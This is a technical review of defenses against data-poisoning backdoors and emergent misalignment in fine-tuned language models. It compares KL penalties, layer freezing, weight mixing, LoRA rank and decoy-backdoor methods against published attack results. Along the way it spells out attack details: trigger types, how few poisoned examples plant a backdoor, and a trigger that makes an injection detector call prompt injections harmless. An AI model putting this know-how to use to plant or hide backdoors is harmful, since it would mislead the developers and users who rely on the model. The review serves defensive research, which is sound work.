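*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested a KL penalty with λ = 0.1 when fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. Each setting had one run. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to general questions and to questions from the same field as the training data.

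| Training data | General, no penalty | General, KL penalty | Same field, no penalty | Same field, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty cut misalignment on general questions by at least 90%. On questions in the same field as the training data, 38 to 69% of the bad answers remained. These answers more closely resemble a backdoor, since a model that gives harmful advice only on legal questions behaves much like one with a topic trigger. Kaczér and colleagues consider the drop in these answers a drawback, because they want customers to be able to train such narrow behaviors. Their preferred method adds 5% of carefully chosen harmless examples to the training data. It prevented most of the general misalignment but left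 the narrow misbehavior at about its original level, so it would be a poor defense against a backdoor.

They also tried penalizing the squared distance between the two models' internal representations instead of their predictions. This had almost no effect on misalignment at the strength they used.

Kaczér and colleagues tested how much the KL penalty interferes with legitimate training by teaching the model algebra problems in which the arithmetic signs had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 0 or 1% to between 30 and 38%, but with the penalty the model learned nothing. The penalty did no harm when they taught the model to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

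The formula above doesn't fully explain the failure in algebra, because it implies that a penalty with λ = 0.1 would leave 91% of every change in place. The penalty may have been stronger in practice because of how the training code averaged the two parts of the loss, or because of the direction of the divergence. The same value of λ may therefore be harmless in one training setup and far too strong in another.

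A developer can also apply the penalty to a separate set of trusted prompts, which leaves the model free to learn from the new data. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to prevent misalignment with limited alignment data, and a simple KL penalty on those data outperformed more sophisticated methods. All seven involved a trade-off between capability and alignment. Trusted prompts also don't contain a backdoor's trigger, so the penalty doesn't constrain the behavior the trigger activates. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* used this limitation deliberately, applying a KL penalty outside medicine to produce models that give bad medical advice but answer general questions normally.

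### Protecting selected tokens or modules

A developer can also protect only the part of an answer where the damage would start. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that when harmful examples undo a chat model's safety training, they mostly change the first few tokens, where the model would normally begin to refuse. The defense multiplies the ordinary gradient at each token position t by

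wₜ = 2 / (1 + (p/p₀)^βₜ)

where p and p₀ are the new and base models' probabilities for the training token, and βₜ sets the strength of the constraint at that position. The weight is 1 at the start of training, when the two models agree. If the new model has become ten times as likely to produce the token, the weight falls to 0.02 with β = 2, the setting for the second to fifth tokens. From the sixth token onward β is 0.1, and the weight is still 0.89.

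Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised the share of harmful requests it complied with from 1.5% to 88.9% without the constraint, and to 4.6% with it. These examples contained no trigger, but the constraint should also make it harder for a trigger to switch off refusals. It would do much less against a backdoor that appears late in the answer, such as an attacker's link after an otherwise correct reply, because the constraint is weak there.

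Lamparth and Reuel froze parts of GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters, 24 layers) while fine-tuning it on text in which 3% of the passages turned toxic after a three-word trigger. Freezing one layer's MLP module lowered the attack success rate from 29% to between 12% and 14%, with no increase in validation loss. Freezing the word embeddings and the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 lowered it to 10%.

The attack was weak to begin with, and Lamparth and Reuel caution that the result may not carry over to stronger attacks or larger models. Freezing layer 13, 16 or 22 also worked about as well as freezing layer 2, which is odd because disabling modules beyond layer 8 in the backdoored model had hardly any effect on the backdoor. Freezing a module may therefore help mainly by making the model harder to change, rather than by protecting the place where it processes the trigger.

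Models can also learn to bypass a constraint of this kind. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) identifies a small set of internal features that control emergent misalignment and discourages fine-tuning from strengthening them. This reduced misalignment by up to 95% without harming the target task, but the misalignment returned after prolonged training. The evidence suggests the model had started to use other features or layers.

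### Mixing base weights back in

A developer who has already trained on the poisoned data can still move the model partway back toward the base model. *Fine-mixing* (2022) combines the suspect model's weights with clean pretrained ones, then fine-tunes the result on a small set of trusted examples to repair the damage.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, tested this on models instruction-tuned on the Alpaca data with 20% of it poisoned. The backdoor made the model answer rudely or aggressively. They kept a random half of the poisoned model's weights, took the rest from a clean model, and fine-tuned the result on 128 clean examples. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), including for a trigger that consists of GPT-4o's style of rewriting an instruction.

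| Trigger | Llama2-7B, no defense | Llama2-7B, clean fine-tuning only | Llama2-7B, fine-mixing | Qwen3-8B, no defense | Qwen3-8B, fine-mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | 83.5% | 80.3% | 10.1% | 48.6% | 0.5% |
| Sentence | 96.3% | 91.3% | 41.3% | 82.1% | 2.3% |
| Syntax | 96.3% | 94.5% | 80.3% | 87.6% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o style | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 60.6% | 0.0% |

Clean fine-tuning alone removed almost all of the GPT-4o-style backdoor from Llama2-7B but had little effect on the other three backdoors. Mixing in clean weights greatly weakened the rare-token and sentence backdoors, but most of the syntactic backdoor survived in both models. A clean model never gave rude answers to the syntactic trigger, so rewriting errors can't explain the 80.3%.

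How well fine-mixing works also depends on the behavior the attacker chose. When the backdoor made Llama2-7B refuse to answer, fine-mixing reduced the rare-token trigger's ASR only from 87.6% to 69.3%. The refusals came from five fixed templates, which the model may retain more easily when half of its weights are replaced. The models had also seen about 10,000 poisoned examples at the 20% poisoning rate, so fine-mixing might do better against a smaller attack.

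## Low-rank fine-tuning compared with full fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also keeps a model close to its base by restricting weight changes to low-rank matrices. Many developers already use it to save memory, so any protection it gave against backdoors would require no extra work.

For an input x, a layer with LoRA computes (W + BA)x, where the original weights W stay frozen. A compresses x to r numbers, where r is the rank, and B expands the result to the size of the layer's output. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million weights, whereas LoRA with rank 8 trains 65,536. Most implementations also multiply BA by α/r, where α is a fixed setting.

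Low-rank fine-tuning may not make a backdoor harder to learn, because the rule behind a trigger is simple and may fit into a low-rank update as easily as the task does. Zhu and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA gave little protection when they tested it alongside moderate fitting.

### Why a low rank might help

In *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) approach the question through the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much training on one example changes the model's output on another. For a model with output F, it is

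K(x, x′) = ∇F(x)ᵀ ∇F(x′)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the trainable weights. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step on x′ also shifts the output on x. In an infinitely wide network the kernel stays constant during training, so comparing two methods at the start is enough.

For a single layer the comparison is short. In full fine-tuning, the gradient of one output with respect to its row of weights is x, and the kernel is xᵀx′. LoRA starts with B at zero and A at random values. The gradient for A is zero at first, because B multiplies it, and the gradient for a row of B is Ax. The kernel is therefore

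(Ax)ᵀ(Ax′) = xᵀAᵀAx′

which differs from the kernel of full fine-tuning by xᵀ(AᵀA − I)x′, where I is the identity matrix.

The eigenvalues of AᵀA − I measure how much less LoRA responds to each direction of the input than full fine-tuning does. The paper's theorem gives r eigenvalues equal to nσ², where σ² is the variance of A's starting values, and sets the rest to zero. The proof in the appendix confirms that those are the eigenvalues of AᵀA, and subtracting the identity lowers each by 1. The correct values are therefore about nσ² − 1 for r directions and −1 for the other n − r. The theorem concludes that no eigenvalue is positive when nσ² is below 1. This is true for the corrected values but would be false for the printed ones, because nσ² is positive.

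Standard software sets σ² to 1/(3n), so nσ² is one third. With rank 8 and 1,024 inputs, LoRA therefore initially responds about a third as strongly as full fine-tuning in 8 directions and not at all in the other 1,016. Liang and colleagues also conclude that LoRA becomes equivalent to full fine-tuning if r = n and σ² = 1/n, but this holds for AᵀA only on average. The eigenvalues of a single random draw of AᵀA range from about 0 to 4, so LoRA would still learn some directions faster than others.

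A backdoor is easiest to learn when the gradients for clean and triggered inputs are nearly perpendicular, since the model can then learn the attacker's answer without disturbing its normal ones. LoRA makes nearly perpendicular gradients less likely. Two unrelated directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03 in magnitude, but about 0.35 after random projection to 8 dimensions. This greater overlap makes the trigger harder to separate from the rest of the text.

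The same overlap should make LoRA more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, in which an attacker flips labels at random to lower the model's accuracy. This attack does the most damage when training on a false label also changes the answers to similar clean inputs.

The argument is only a rough guide, because it describes the start of training and A begins to change as soon as B is no longer zero. A weaker response in every direction also slows the learning of clean examples, which developers usually offset with a higher learning rate.

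### Tests against full fine-tuning

Liang and colleagues compared LoRA at rank 8 with full fine-tuning by training BERT-large on six two-class tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. They ran each setting five times and used a fixed string of punctuation as the trigger. Over a range of poisoning rates, LoRA did up to 30% better than full fine-tuning on triggered inputs in SST-2 and in QQP, a set of question pairs that may be duplicates. On CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical, the two methods did about equally well. When the attack flipped labels at random, LoRA was less accurate than full fine-tuning, and the gap widened as the share of false labels grew.

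They also tested four other attacks and published accuracy, precision and recall on the triggered inputs. The table shows the attack success rates (ASR) that these figures imply.

| Attack | ASR, full fine-tuning | ASR, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Several trigger words | 33% | 19% |
| Writing style | 49% | 27% |
| Trigger in the instruction | 99% | 95% |
| Clean-label poison | 12% | 11% |

LoRA roughly halved the first two rates but barely weakened the instruction attack. The clean-label attack hardly worked with either LoRA or full fine-tuning, given that a model trained on clean data makes the same error about 8% of the time.

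Raising the rank from 4 to 512 made LoRA more vulnerable to the backdoor. Lowering it made false labels more harmful, and accuracy on SST-2 fell significantly at ranks below 16. Reducing the initial variance of LoRA's A matrix also helped against the backdoor but had little effect on the damage from false labels. The theory predicts only the first of these two effects.

The rank comparison also varied the learning rate, which was 3 × 10⁻⁵ for low-rank LoRA and a tenth of that for high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning. A higher learning rate usually makes a backdoor easier to learn, so this difference probably doesn't explain why low ranks resisted the backdoor better, but it makes it hard to tell how much of the effect came from rank.

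LoRA's advantage was much smaller in a text generator. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on the Alpaca instructions with 2% poisoned examples, which taught the model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. Three attacks had success rates of 87 to 93% with full fine-tuning and 85 to 89% with LoRA. The percentages are consistent with a test of 99 prompts, in which case the differences would be two, four and six prompts.

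Yan and colleagues used LoRA to test their topic triggers on Alpaca models too large for them to fine-tune fully. The table shows how many percentage points higher the share of negative answers was with 1% poison than with a clean model trained the same way.

| Topic | Full, 7B | LoRA, 7B | LoRA, 13B | LoRA, 30B | LoRA, 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 44.5 | 31.5 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 40.0 |
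| OpenAI | 66.0 | 58.0 | 52.0 | 60.5 | 67.0 |
| Abortion | 22.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 12.5 |

At 7 billion parameters, LoRA reduced the effect for every topic and almost eliminated it for abortion. Yan and colleagues suspect that abortion is the hardest topic to slant because the model's original training data already contained so much about it, and a low-rank update may be too weak to override what the model learned. The LoRA and full fine-tuning runs used different training settings, so rank may not be the only cause. In the largest model, most of LoRA's protection disappeared, except on abortion.

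### How little poison a LoRA run needs

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) measured the smallest number of poisoned examples that plants a backdoor through LoRA. Lelle trained chat versions of Qwen 2.5 to recognize prompt injections, which are texts meant to hijack another model. The clean training set had 546 examples. Each poisoned example was an injection labeled harmless and preceded by "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standard. The LoRA rank was 16, and each run took 200 steps. Some figures in the table are averages of three runs, and others come from a single run.

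| Poisoned examples | ASR, 1.5 billion parameters | ASR, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 26% |
| 10 | 2% | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |

The smaller model needed 23 poisoned examples, about 4% of the data, to reach an attack success rate reliably above 90%. The larger one needed 15, or 2.7%. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed. Lelle didn't run full fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show whether LoRA raised these numbers, but LoRA doesn't stop an attacker with a few dozen examples.

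Near the threshold, results depended heavily on chance. With five poisoned examples, the ASR of the 7-billion-parameter model ranged from 3% to 58% over three runs. Lelle attributes such differences to which examples received the trigger. However, the random seed also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the data, so any of these could be responsible. A developer who tests a defense with only one run near the threshold could get a low ASR by chance and wrongly conclude that the defense worked.

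Rank also affected the attack success rate (ASR). With 25 poisoned examples and the smaller model, ASR was 53% at rank 8 and 100% at ranks 16 and 32. Clean accuracy stayed between 95% and 97%. Because α was the same at every rank, the factor α/r was largest at rank 8, so a smaller update is a less likely explanation for the weaker backdoor. *Poison with Style* (2026) reports the same trend for a code model, where the attack became more successful as the rank rose from 4 to 32.

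The adapters learned a broader trigger than the one in the data. With 50 poisoned examples, other RFC citations activated the backdoor in the smaller Qwen model 96% of the time. Citations of other standards in the same form activated it only 17% of the time, so the learned trigger was mostly the term "RFC". With 20 examples the backdoor was narrower, and new RFC citations activated it about half as often as the original citation did.

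Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the same kind of data, reacted to "per" instead. In the two runs where the model learned the backdoor, openings beginning with those letters succeeded 84 to 90% of the time, including a nonsense phrase that started with "perfunctory". Other openings succeeded 6 to 10% of the time. A low rank therefore doesn't limit the backdoor to the exact wording of the poison. This also has a drawback for the attacker, because a backdoor that reacts to a common word is more likely to show up in ordinary use.

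In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the adapters' weights distinguished the 30 poisoned adapters from the four clean ones. The size of the update varied more from one matrix to another in every poisoned adapter than in any clean one. The same measure failed at 7 billion parameters, where the random starting weights affected it more than the poison did.

### Adding frequency scaling and trusted gradients

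*Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), introduces MuScleLoRA, which strengthens LoRA with two further measures. The method starts from an analysis of how a model's output varies with its input. Neural networks tend to fit low-frequency functions first, which are functions whose output changes slowly as the input changes.

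Wu and colleagues trained BERT-base on SST-2 with word and sentence triggers and analyzed the frequency content of its outputs on clean and triggered inputs separately. The high-frequency share was about a hundred times smaller on triggered inputs than on clean ones, and the model learned the backdoor sooner than the task, whereas moderate fitting relies on the model learning the task first. The low frequency follows partly from the setup, since all triggered inputs have the same target label and a constant function has no high-frequency part. A backdoor that produces varied, slanted answers might have a quite different frequency spectrum.

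MuScleLoRA first multiplies the compressed input in one of the last layers by fixed factors s, so that the layer computes

Wx + B(s ⊙ Ax)

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists number by number. Stretching the input of a function lowers its frequency. For example, sin(10x) changes quickly with x but slowly with 10x. The scaling is meant to make the clean task smoother in this way, so that the model learns it earlier. But this part of the layer is linear, and the factors don't allow it to compute anything new. They mainly change how fast different parts of A and B learn.

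The second measure requires a few dozen trusted examples. At each step, the procedure computes the gradient g on a batch of untrusted data and the gradient g_c on a batch of trusted data. It projects the first onto the second and then mixes the result with the original:

g_a = (|g · g_c| / ‖g_c‖²) g_c

ĝ = (1 − μ) g_a + μ g

The model trains on ĝ, and μ rises from zero during training. At the start, the trusted examples alone set the direction of each step, and the untrusted data affects only its length. Later, the part of g perpendicular to g_c is scaled by μ. With μ = 0.1, the update loses nine tenths of that part, whether it comes from poison or from clean examples that differ from the trusted ones.

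The table shows results on SST-2 with 10% poison. Wu and colleagues used Llama2-7B as a classifier.

| Model | Trigger | ASR, no defense | ASR, LoRA | ASR, MuScleLoRA | Accuracy, no defense | Accuracy, MuScleLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Word | 94.6% | 65.6% | 12.9% | 91.3% | 86.5% |
| BERT-base | Sentence | 99.9% | 96.2% | 19.0% | 91.0% | 86.8% |
| BERT-base | Syntax | 93.5% | 53.0% | 25.1% | 91.1% | 87.6% |
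| BERT-base | Style | 77.2% | 57.2% | 33.2% | 91.7% | 87.8% |
| Llama2-7B | Word | 98.1% | 16.6% | 10.6% | 95.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama2-7B | Sentence | 100% | 93.5% | 13.9% | 94.7% | 94.1% |
| Llama2-7B | Syntax | 96.1% | 78.1% | 26.9% | 96.1% | 94.6% |
| Llama2-7B | Style | 98.6% | 93.9% | 39.0% | 96.4% | 94.7% |

Plain LoRA came close to removing only one of the eight backdoors, the word trigger in Llama2-7B. Its result for the sentence trigger in that model is unreliable, because accuracy on clean inputs was only 59%. MuScleLoRA reduced the attack success rates of the word, sentence and syntactic triggers to roughly the rate that Liu and colleagues measured for a clean classifier on SST-2. It lowered accuracy by about four points in BERT and less than two in Llama2-7B.

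The trusted examples account for much of this success. With the sentence trigger on AG News, the ASR was 100% with LoRA alone, 99.9% with LoRA and scaling, and 4.1% with LoRA and gradient alignment. Gradient alignment without LoRA also left the ASR at 100%, so the defense needed both the low rank and the trusted data. In that test, scaling mainly served to restore accuracy, which rose from 84.9% to 87.7% when scaling was added to LoRA and gradient alignment.

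Gradient alignment requires trusted data. Wu and colleagues note that finding suitable scaling factors for a given model takes preliminary training runs, and they tested only classifiers.

### Backdoors already in the base model

A developer may also download a base model that already contains a backdoor and fine-tune it on clean data. In this case, LoRA's restrictions help the attacker. The backdoor remains in the frozen weights, and clean examples without the trigger do not directly train the adapter to cancel it. Full fine-tuning changes the original weights, so it may overwrite the backdoor by accident.

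Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They planted backdoors using IMDB film reviews, then fine-tuned the models on clean SST-2 data.

| Model | Trigger | ASR after full fine-tuning | ASR after LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Rare word | 77.6% | 99.7% |
| BERT | Sentence | 68.2% | 100% |
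| BERT | Syntax | 67.9% | 79.3% |
| LLaMA | Sentence | 14.2% | 100% |

The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning is large for LLaMA but smaller for BERT, where full fine-tuning also left most of each backdoor in place. Other methods that train few weights behaved like LoRA. In RoBERTa, the average ASR was 90% after one such method and 59% after a variant with more trainable weights, which fits the idea that changing more weights erases more of the backdoor. Backdoors survived LoRA even better when the attacker had planted them with the same dataset the developer later used. LLaMA's average ASR was 99.5% in that case and 90.3% when the datasets differed.

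Zhao and colleagues use this persistence to detect inputs that contain the trigger. They train a second copy of the suspect model on clean inputs with random labels, again changing only a few weights. The copy then has low confidence on ordinary inputs but high confidence when the trigger appears, so the developer can reject any input that it classifies with very high confidence. For BERT models fine-tuned with LoRA, this cut the ASR to 7.9% for the rare word and 17.8% for the sentence. It also lowered accuracy by two and six points, because the detector rejected some clean inputs.

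*Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) proposes RoRA, a regularized version of LoRA for removing backdoors from a base model. On RoBERTa with a rare-token trigger, RoRA kept ASR low and accuracy high over a broad range of ranks, though ASR rose to 69% at one setting of α. The paper also reports that poisoned base models can already do the task fairly well before LoRA training, which may help explain why plain LoRA changes them so little.

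### Rank, training settings, task and data

The experiments on poisoned data suggest that a low rank raises the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs but doesn't limit what the attacker can teach. In Lelle's test, 25 examples were barely more than the attack needed at rank 16, and rank 8 halved the attack success rate. Lelle didn't try more than 25 examples at rank 8, so how many more the attacker would need is unknown. When poison made up 10% of the data, plain LoRA did not protect against most triggers.

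Training settings may matter as much as rank. LoRA usually runs at a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, and Souly and colleagues found that a higher rate reduced the number of poisoned examples needed to implant a backdoor. A developer who lowers the rank and then raises the learning rate to recover performance could lose some of the protection. Researchers have studied the optimizer less in these comparisons, although Clarke and colleagues vary both optimizer and rank in their study of diluted poison.

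The task limits how low the rank can go. A two-class problem may need very little capacity, and Lelle's classifier lost no accuracy at rank 8. Teaching a model a new language or a large body of specialized knowledge could require a much higher rank, which may also be high enough to learn the backdoor. Liang and colleagues recommend the lowest rank that still meets the developer's performance requirements. They also found that false labels, which are common in data that nobody has attacked, do more harm at low ranks.

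Dataset size is hard to separate from the other factors. Lelle used only 546 clean examples, and the model trained on each one five or six times in 200 steps. In a dataset a hundred times larger, the same 23 poisoned examples would make up about 0.04% of the data. The model would train on only one or two of them in 200 steps, but on all 23 repeatedly over several full passes.

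## Planting a known backdoor and removing it

A developer can also counter an unknown backdoor by planting a second one. The developer chooses its trigger and response, trains the model to learn them, and then trains the model to ignore the trigger. This helps only if removing the planted backdoor also weakens the attacker's. Researchers who propose the method argue that it does, because different backdoors rely partly on the same internal mechanisms.

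### Imitating an unknown trigger

An earlier method, *Simulate and Eliminate* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), looks for a substitute for the attacker's trigger instead of planting a new one. The paper begins with the easy case, in which the defender knows the trigger. The defender inserts it into clean prompts and trains the model to give the normal answers. Gradient ascent on the poisoned responses would be less precise, because they often contain a useful answer after the attacker's words, and the model would unlearn that too.

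If the trigger is unknown, the defender freezes the model, places a few vectors in front of the prompt, and trains them until the model produces the attacker's response. The defender then freezes the vectors and trains the model to answer normally when they are present.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested this on Llama2-7B and Qwen1.5-4B, poisoning 5% of the data so that the models began their answers with "You are stupid" whenever the prompt contained "Current year 2023". The defense cut the attack success rate from almost 100% to at most 0.34%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same clean data left it at 95% or more. The defense worked even when the defender knew only the first token of the attacker's response, but scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, then fell by 2 to 4.5 points. They fell by less than one point when the defender used the real trigger, so the learned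 vectors imitate it imperfectly.

The method requires someone to have noticed the bad output, and it assumes that this output starts with recognizable words. Slanted answers about a politician don't start that way. With a decoy, no one needs to have noticed the bad output, because the defender writes both the trigger and the response.

### Merging and breaking with four decoys

Kim and Lee, who used fine-mixing as a baseline, propose MB-Defense, which assumes no knowledge of the attacker's trigger or behavior. The defender picks four short strings, such as "mn" and "bb", as decoy triggers and pairs each with its own fixed sequence of random words. For each decoy, the defender replaces 1% of the Alpaca training data, or about 520 examples. The model then trains on all the data, including the attacker's poisoned examples.

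After this stage, a trigger sometimes produces another backdoor's behavior. In the experiment where the attacker's backdoor made Qwen3-8B refuse to answer, all four decoy triggers also produced some refusals, and the attacker's trigger sometimes produced the decoys' random words.

The second stage uses 128 clean examples, few enough to check by hand. The defender makes a copy of each example with each decoy trigger and trains on the loss

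L = −log π(y | x) − λ log σ(r), where r = π(y | x_d) / π(y_d | x_d)

Here x is the clean prompt, y is its normal answer, x_d is the prompt with a decoy trigger, and y_d is the decoy's random words. π is the probability the model assigns to a response, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and λ is 0.1. The first part preserves normal answers to normal prompts. The second part rewards the model for preferring the normal answer when the decoy trigger is present.

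The printed formula would do little against a strong decoy. Its second part pushes log r upward with strength λr(1 − σ(r)). If the model assigns the random words a thousand times the probability of the normal answer, r is 0.001 and the strength is only 0.0005λ. Applying σ to log r instead would give a strength of λ/(1 + r), or 0.999λ. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common preference-training method, uses such a logarithm. Kim and Lee based the term partly on their own variant of DPO, so their code probably uses the logarithm too.

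The table shows results for a backdoor that makes the model rude. Clean accuracy is the share of 218 ordinary instructions that the model followed correctly, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Model | Trigger | ASR, no defense | ASR, MB-Defense | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, MB-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | Rare token | 83.5% | 0.9% | 54.6% | 54.6% |
| Llama2-7B | Sentence | 96.3% | 0.5% | 50.9% | 54.1% |
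| Llama2-7B | Syntax | 96.3% | 0.0% | 56.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama2-7B | GPT-4o style | 83.5% | 0.0% | 42.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Rare token | 48.6% | 0.5% | 84.9% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Sentence | 82.1% | 0.0% | 80.7% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Syntax | 87.6% | 0.0% | 83.5% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o style | 60.6% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 76.6% |

MB-Defense removed the syntactic backdoor, which fine-mixing had left mostly intact. When the attacker wanted refusals instead of rudeness, the attack success rate fell to at most 3.7%.

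The defense lowers accuracy considerably on Qwen3-8B. The defended models score 9 to 14 points below the 90.4% the model reached when trained on clean data. The poison caused part of this loss, but fine-mixing kept accuracy at 85 to 88% on the same poisoned data. The figures may contain an error, since three of the four Qwen3-8B accuracies are identical for rudeness and refusals, although these were separately trained models. Kim and Lee ran the defense only on poisoned data, so their results don't show how much it would lower accuracy on clean data.

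All these attacks poisoned 20% of the data, or about 10,400 examples. Kim and Lee chose this rate because the undefended attacks were weaker at 10%. On Qwen3-8B, the ASR at that rate was 13% for the rare token and 70% for the syntactic trigger. They didn't test the defense at 10%. Other researchers have planted backdoors with fewer than 100 examples, and the low learning rate here may be one reason these attacks needed so many more. Nobody has tested whether the backdoors would still merge in such a small attack, where the decoys would greatly outnumber the poisoned examples.

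The number of decoys also matters. The next table shows ASR for the rude behavior on Qwen3-1.7B.

| Decoy triggers | Rare token | Sentence | Syntax | GPT-4o style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 7.3% | 95.9% | 43.6% | 94.0% |
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 78.9% | 97.2% | 81.7% | 38.5% |

With six decoys, the rare-token attack succeeded more than ten times as often as with no defense. Kim and Lee suspect that the model had learned to give a special response to any odd pattern. Clean accuracy was also 9 to 13 points lower than with four decoys. That drop could alert a developer to the problem, but a single decoy more than doubled the syntactic trigger's attack success rate.

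The defense can also fail if the decoys are too rare or their responses are normal sentences. When each decoy appeared in only 0.1% of the data, the syntactic trigger still succeeded 83% of the time on Llama2-7B. When the decoys' responses were normal sentences instead of random words, the attack success rate for the rude behavior was between 17% and 80%, and clean accuracy fell to 22 to 35%. Kim and Lee argue that normal sentences resemble good answers, so penalizing them damages the model's ordinary writing.

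### A decoy with the attacker's goal

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses a single decoy backdoor with the same kind of behavior as the attacker's. Most of its experiments concern backdoors that make a chat model comply with harmful requests.

They first measured how similarly different backdoors affect the model. For a prompt x and a trigger t, the trigger-activated change at layer ℓ is

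Δh_ℓ(x, t) = h_ℓ(x with t) − h_ℓ(x)

where h_ℓ is the model's internal representation at the prompt's last token. They averaged this change over 50 prompts and compared the averages for two triggers by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

The similarity varied widely in the lower layers. In the middle and later layers, it was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as biblical and Shakespearean style, and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. Iwahana and colleagues take this as evidence that the backdoors share the mechanism that switches a model from refusing to complying.

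The defense adds three small datasets:

- The dummy dataset pairs 200 harmful requests containing the decoy trigger, "BadMagic", with harmful answers.
- The safe dataset pairs harmful requests without a trigger with refusals, so that fine-tuning doesn't weaken the model's safety training.
- The removal dataset pairs 200 harmful requests containing the decoy trigger with refusals.

The developer mixes the first two into the untrusted data and trains as usual, then fine-tunes briefly on the third. In the tests, the untrusted data consisted of 20,000 clean examples and 200 poisoned ones (about 1%). The table shows ASR before and after the removal stage. It also shows utility, which is GPT-4o's rating of the model's ordinary answers from 0 to 10.

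| Model | Unknown trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random string | 76.8% | 1.0% | 5.17 | 5.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Style | 89.9% | 2.0% | 5.42 | 5.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Syntax | 69.7% | 0.0% | 5.19 | 5.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random string | 81.8% | 2.0% | 5.09 | 5.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Style | 87.9% | 3.0% | 4.99 | 5.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Syntax | 70.7% | 1.0% | 4.94 | 5.49 |
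| Mistral-7B | Random string | 80.8% | 1.0% | 4.53 | 4.70 |
| Mistral-7B | Style | 83.8% | 1.0% | 4.44 | 4.46 |
| Mistral-7B | Syntax | 51.5% | 0.0% | 4.55 | 4.68 |

Utility rose slightly in every case. The defense also worked on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters and against three unknown backdoors at once. A developer can also apply it to a finished model, but this lowered Mistral's utility from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2.

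Ordinary safety training doesn't explain the whole effect. When Iwahana and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned Llama models on the safe dataset alone, ASR was still 58% for the random-string trigger, 88% for the style trigger and 24% for the syntactic trigger. Planting and removing a decoy in the same models instead brought ASR down to 1%, 7% and 2%. But they didn't try the removal dataset without first planting the decoy, so the effect could come simply from teaching the model to refuse harmful requests that contain odd text.

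Another of their measurements suggests that the removal stage does make refusals broader. Before planting a biblical-style decoy, they tested that style on models whose only backdoor was triggered by a random string or a sentence structure. These models still complied with 72 to 86% of harmful requests in biblical style. Rewriting a request in that style probably gets it past the refusals or garbles it, so part of the style trigger's high ASR may not come from the poison. The removal stage lowers that ASR to 1 to 3%, so it probably does more than remove the backdoor.

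### When the defender guesses the wrong behavior

The defender has to know what the attacker wants the model to do, but not the trigger. If the defender guesses the behavior correctly, the method also works for other behaviors. On Mistral-7B, a decoy that inserted an insult before each answer reduced the ASR of an unknown backdoor with the same insult from at least 93.5% to 2% or less. On Llama, a decoy that produced wrong answers to math problems raised accuracy under an unknown backdoor of the same kind from 2% to 70.5% when the attacker's trigger was present.

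In the cross-task test, the decoy taught the insult while the unknown backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests.

| Model | ASR before removal | ASR after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 48.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 82.8% | 83.8% |

Iwahana and colleagues write that the method barely reduced ASR. That description fits Mistral better than Qwen, whose ASR fell by 34 points. All three backdoors still remained dangerous, and Qwen's utility dropped by one point. The researchers suggest planting several decoys for different behaviors, which would take more resources and could reduce utility. Since an attacker can choose almost any behavior, no set of decoys would cover every possible backdoor.

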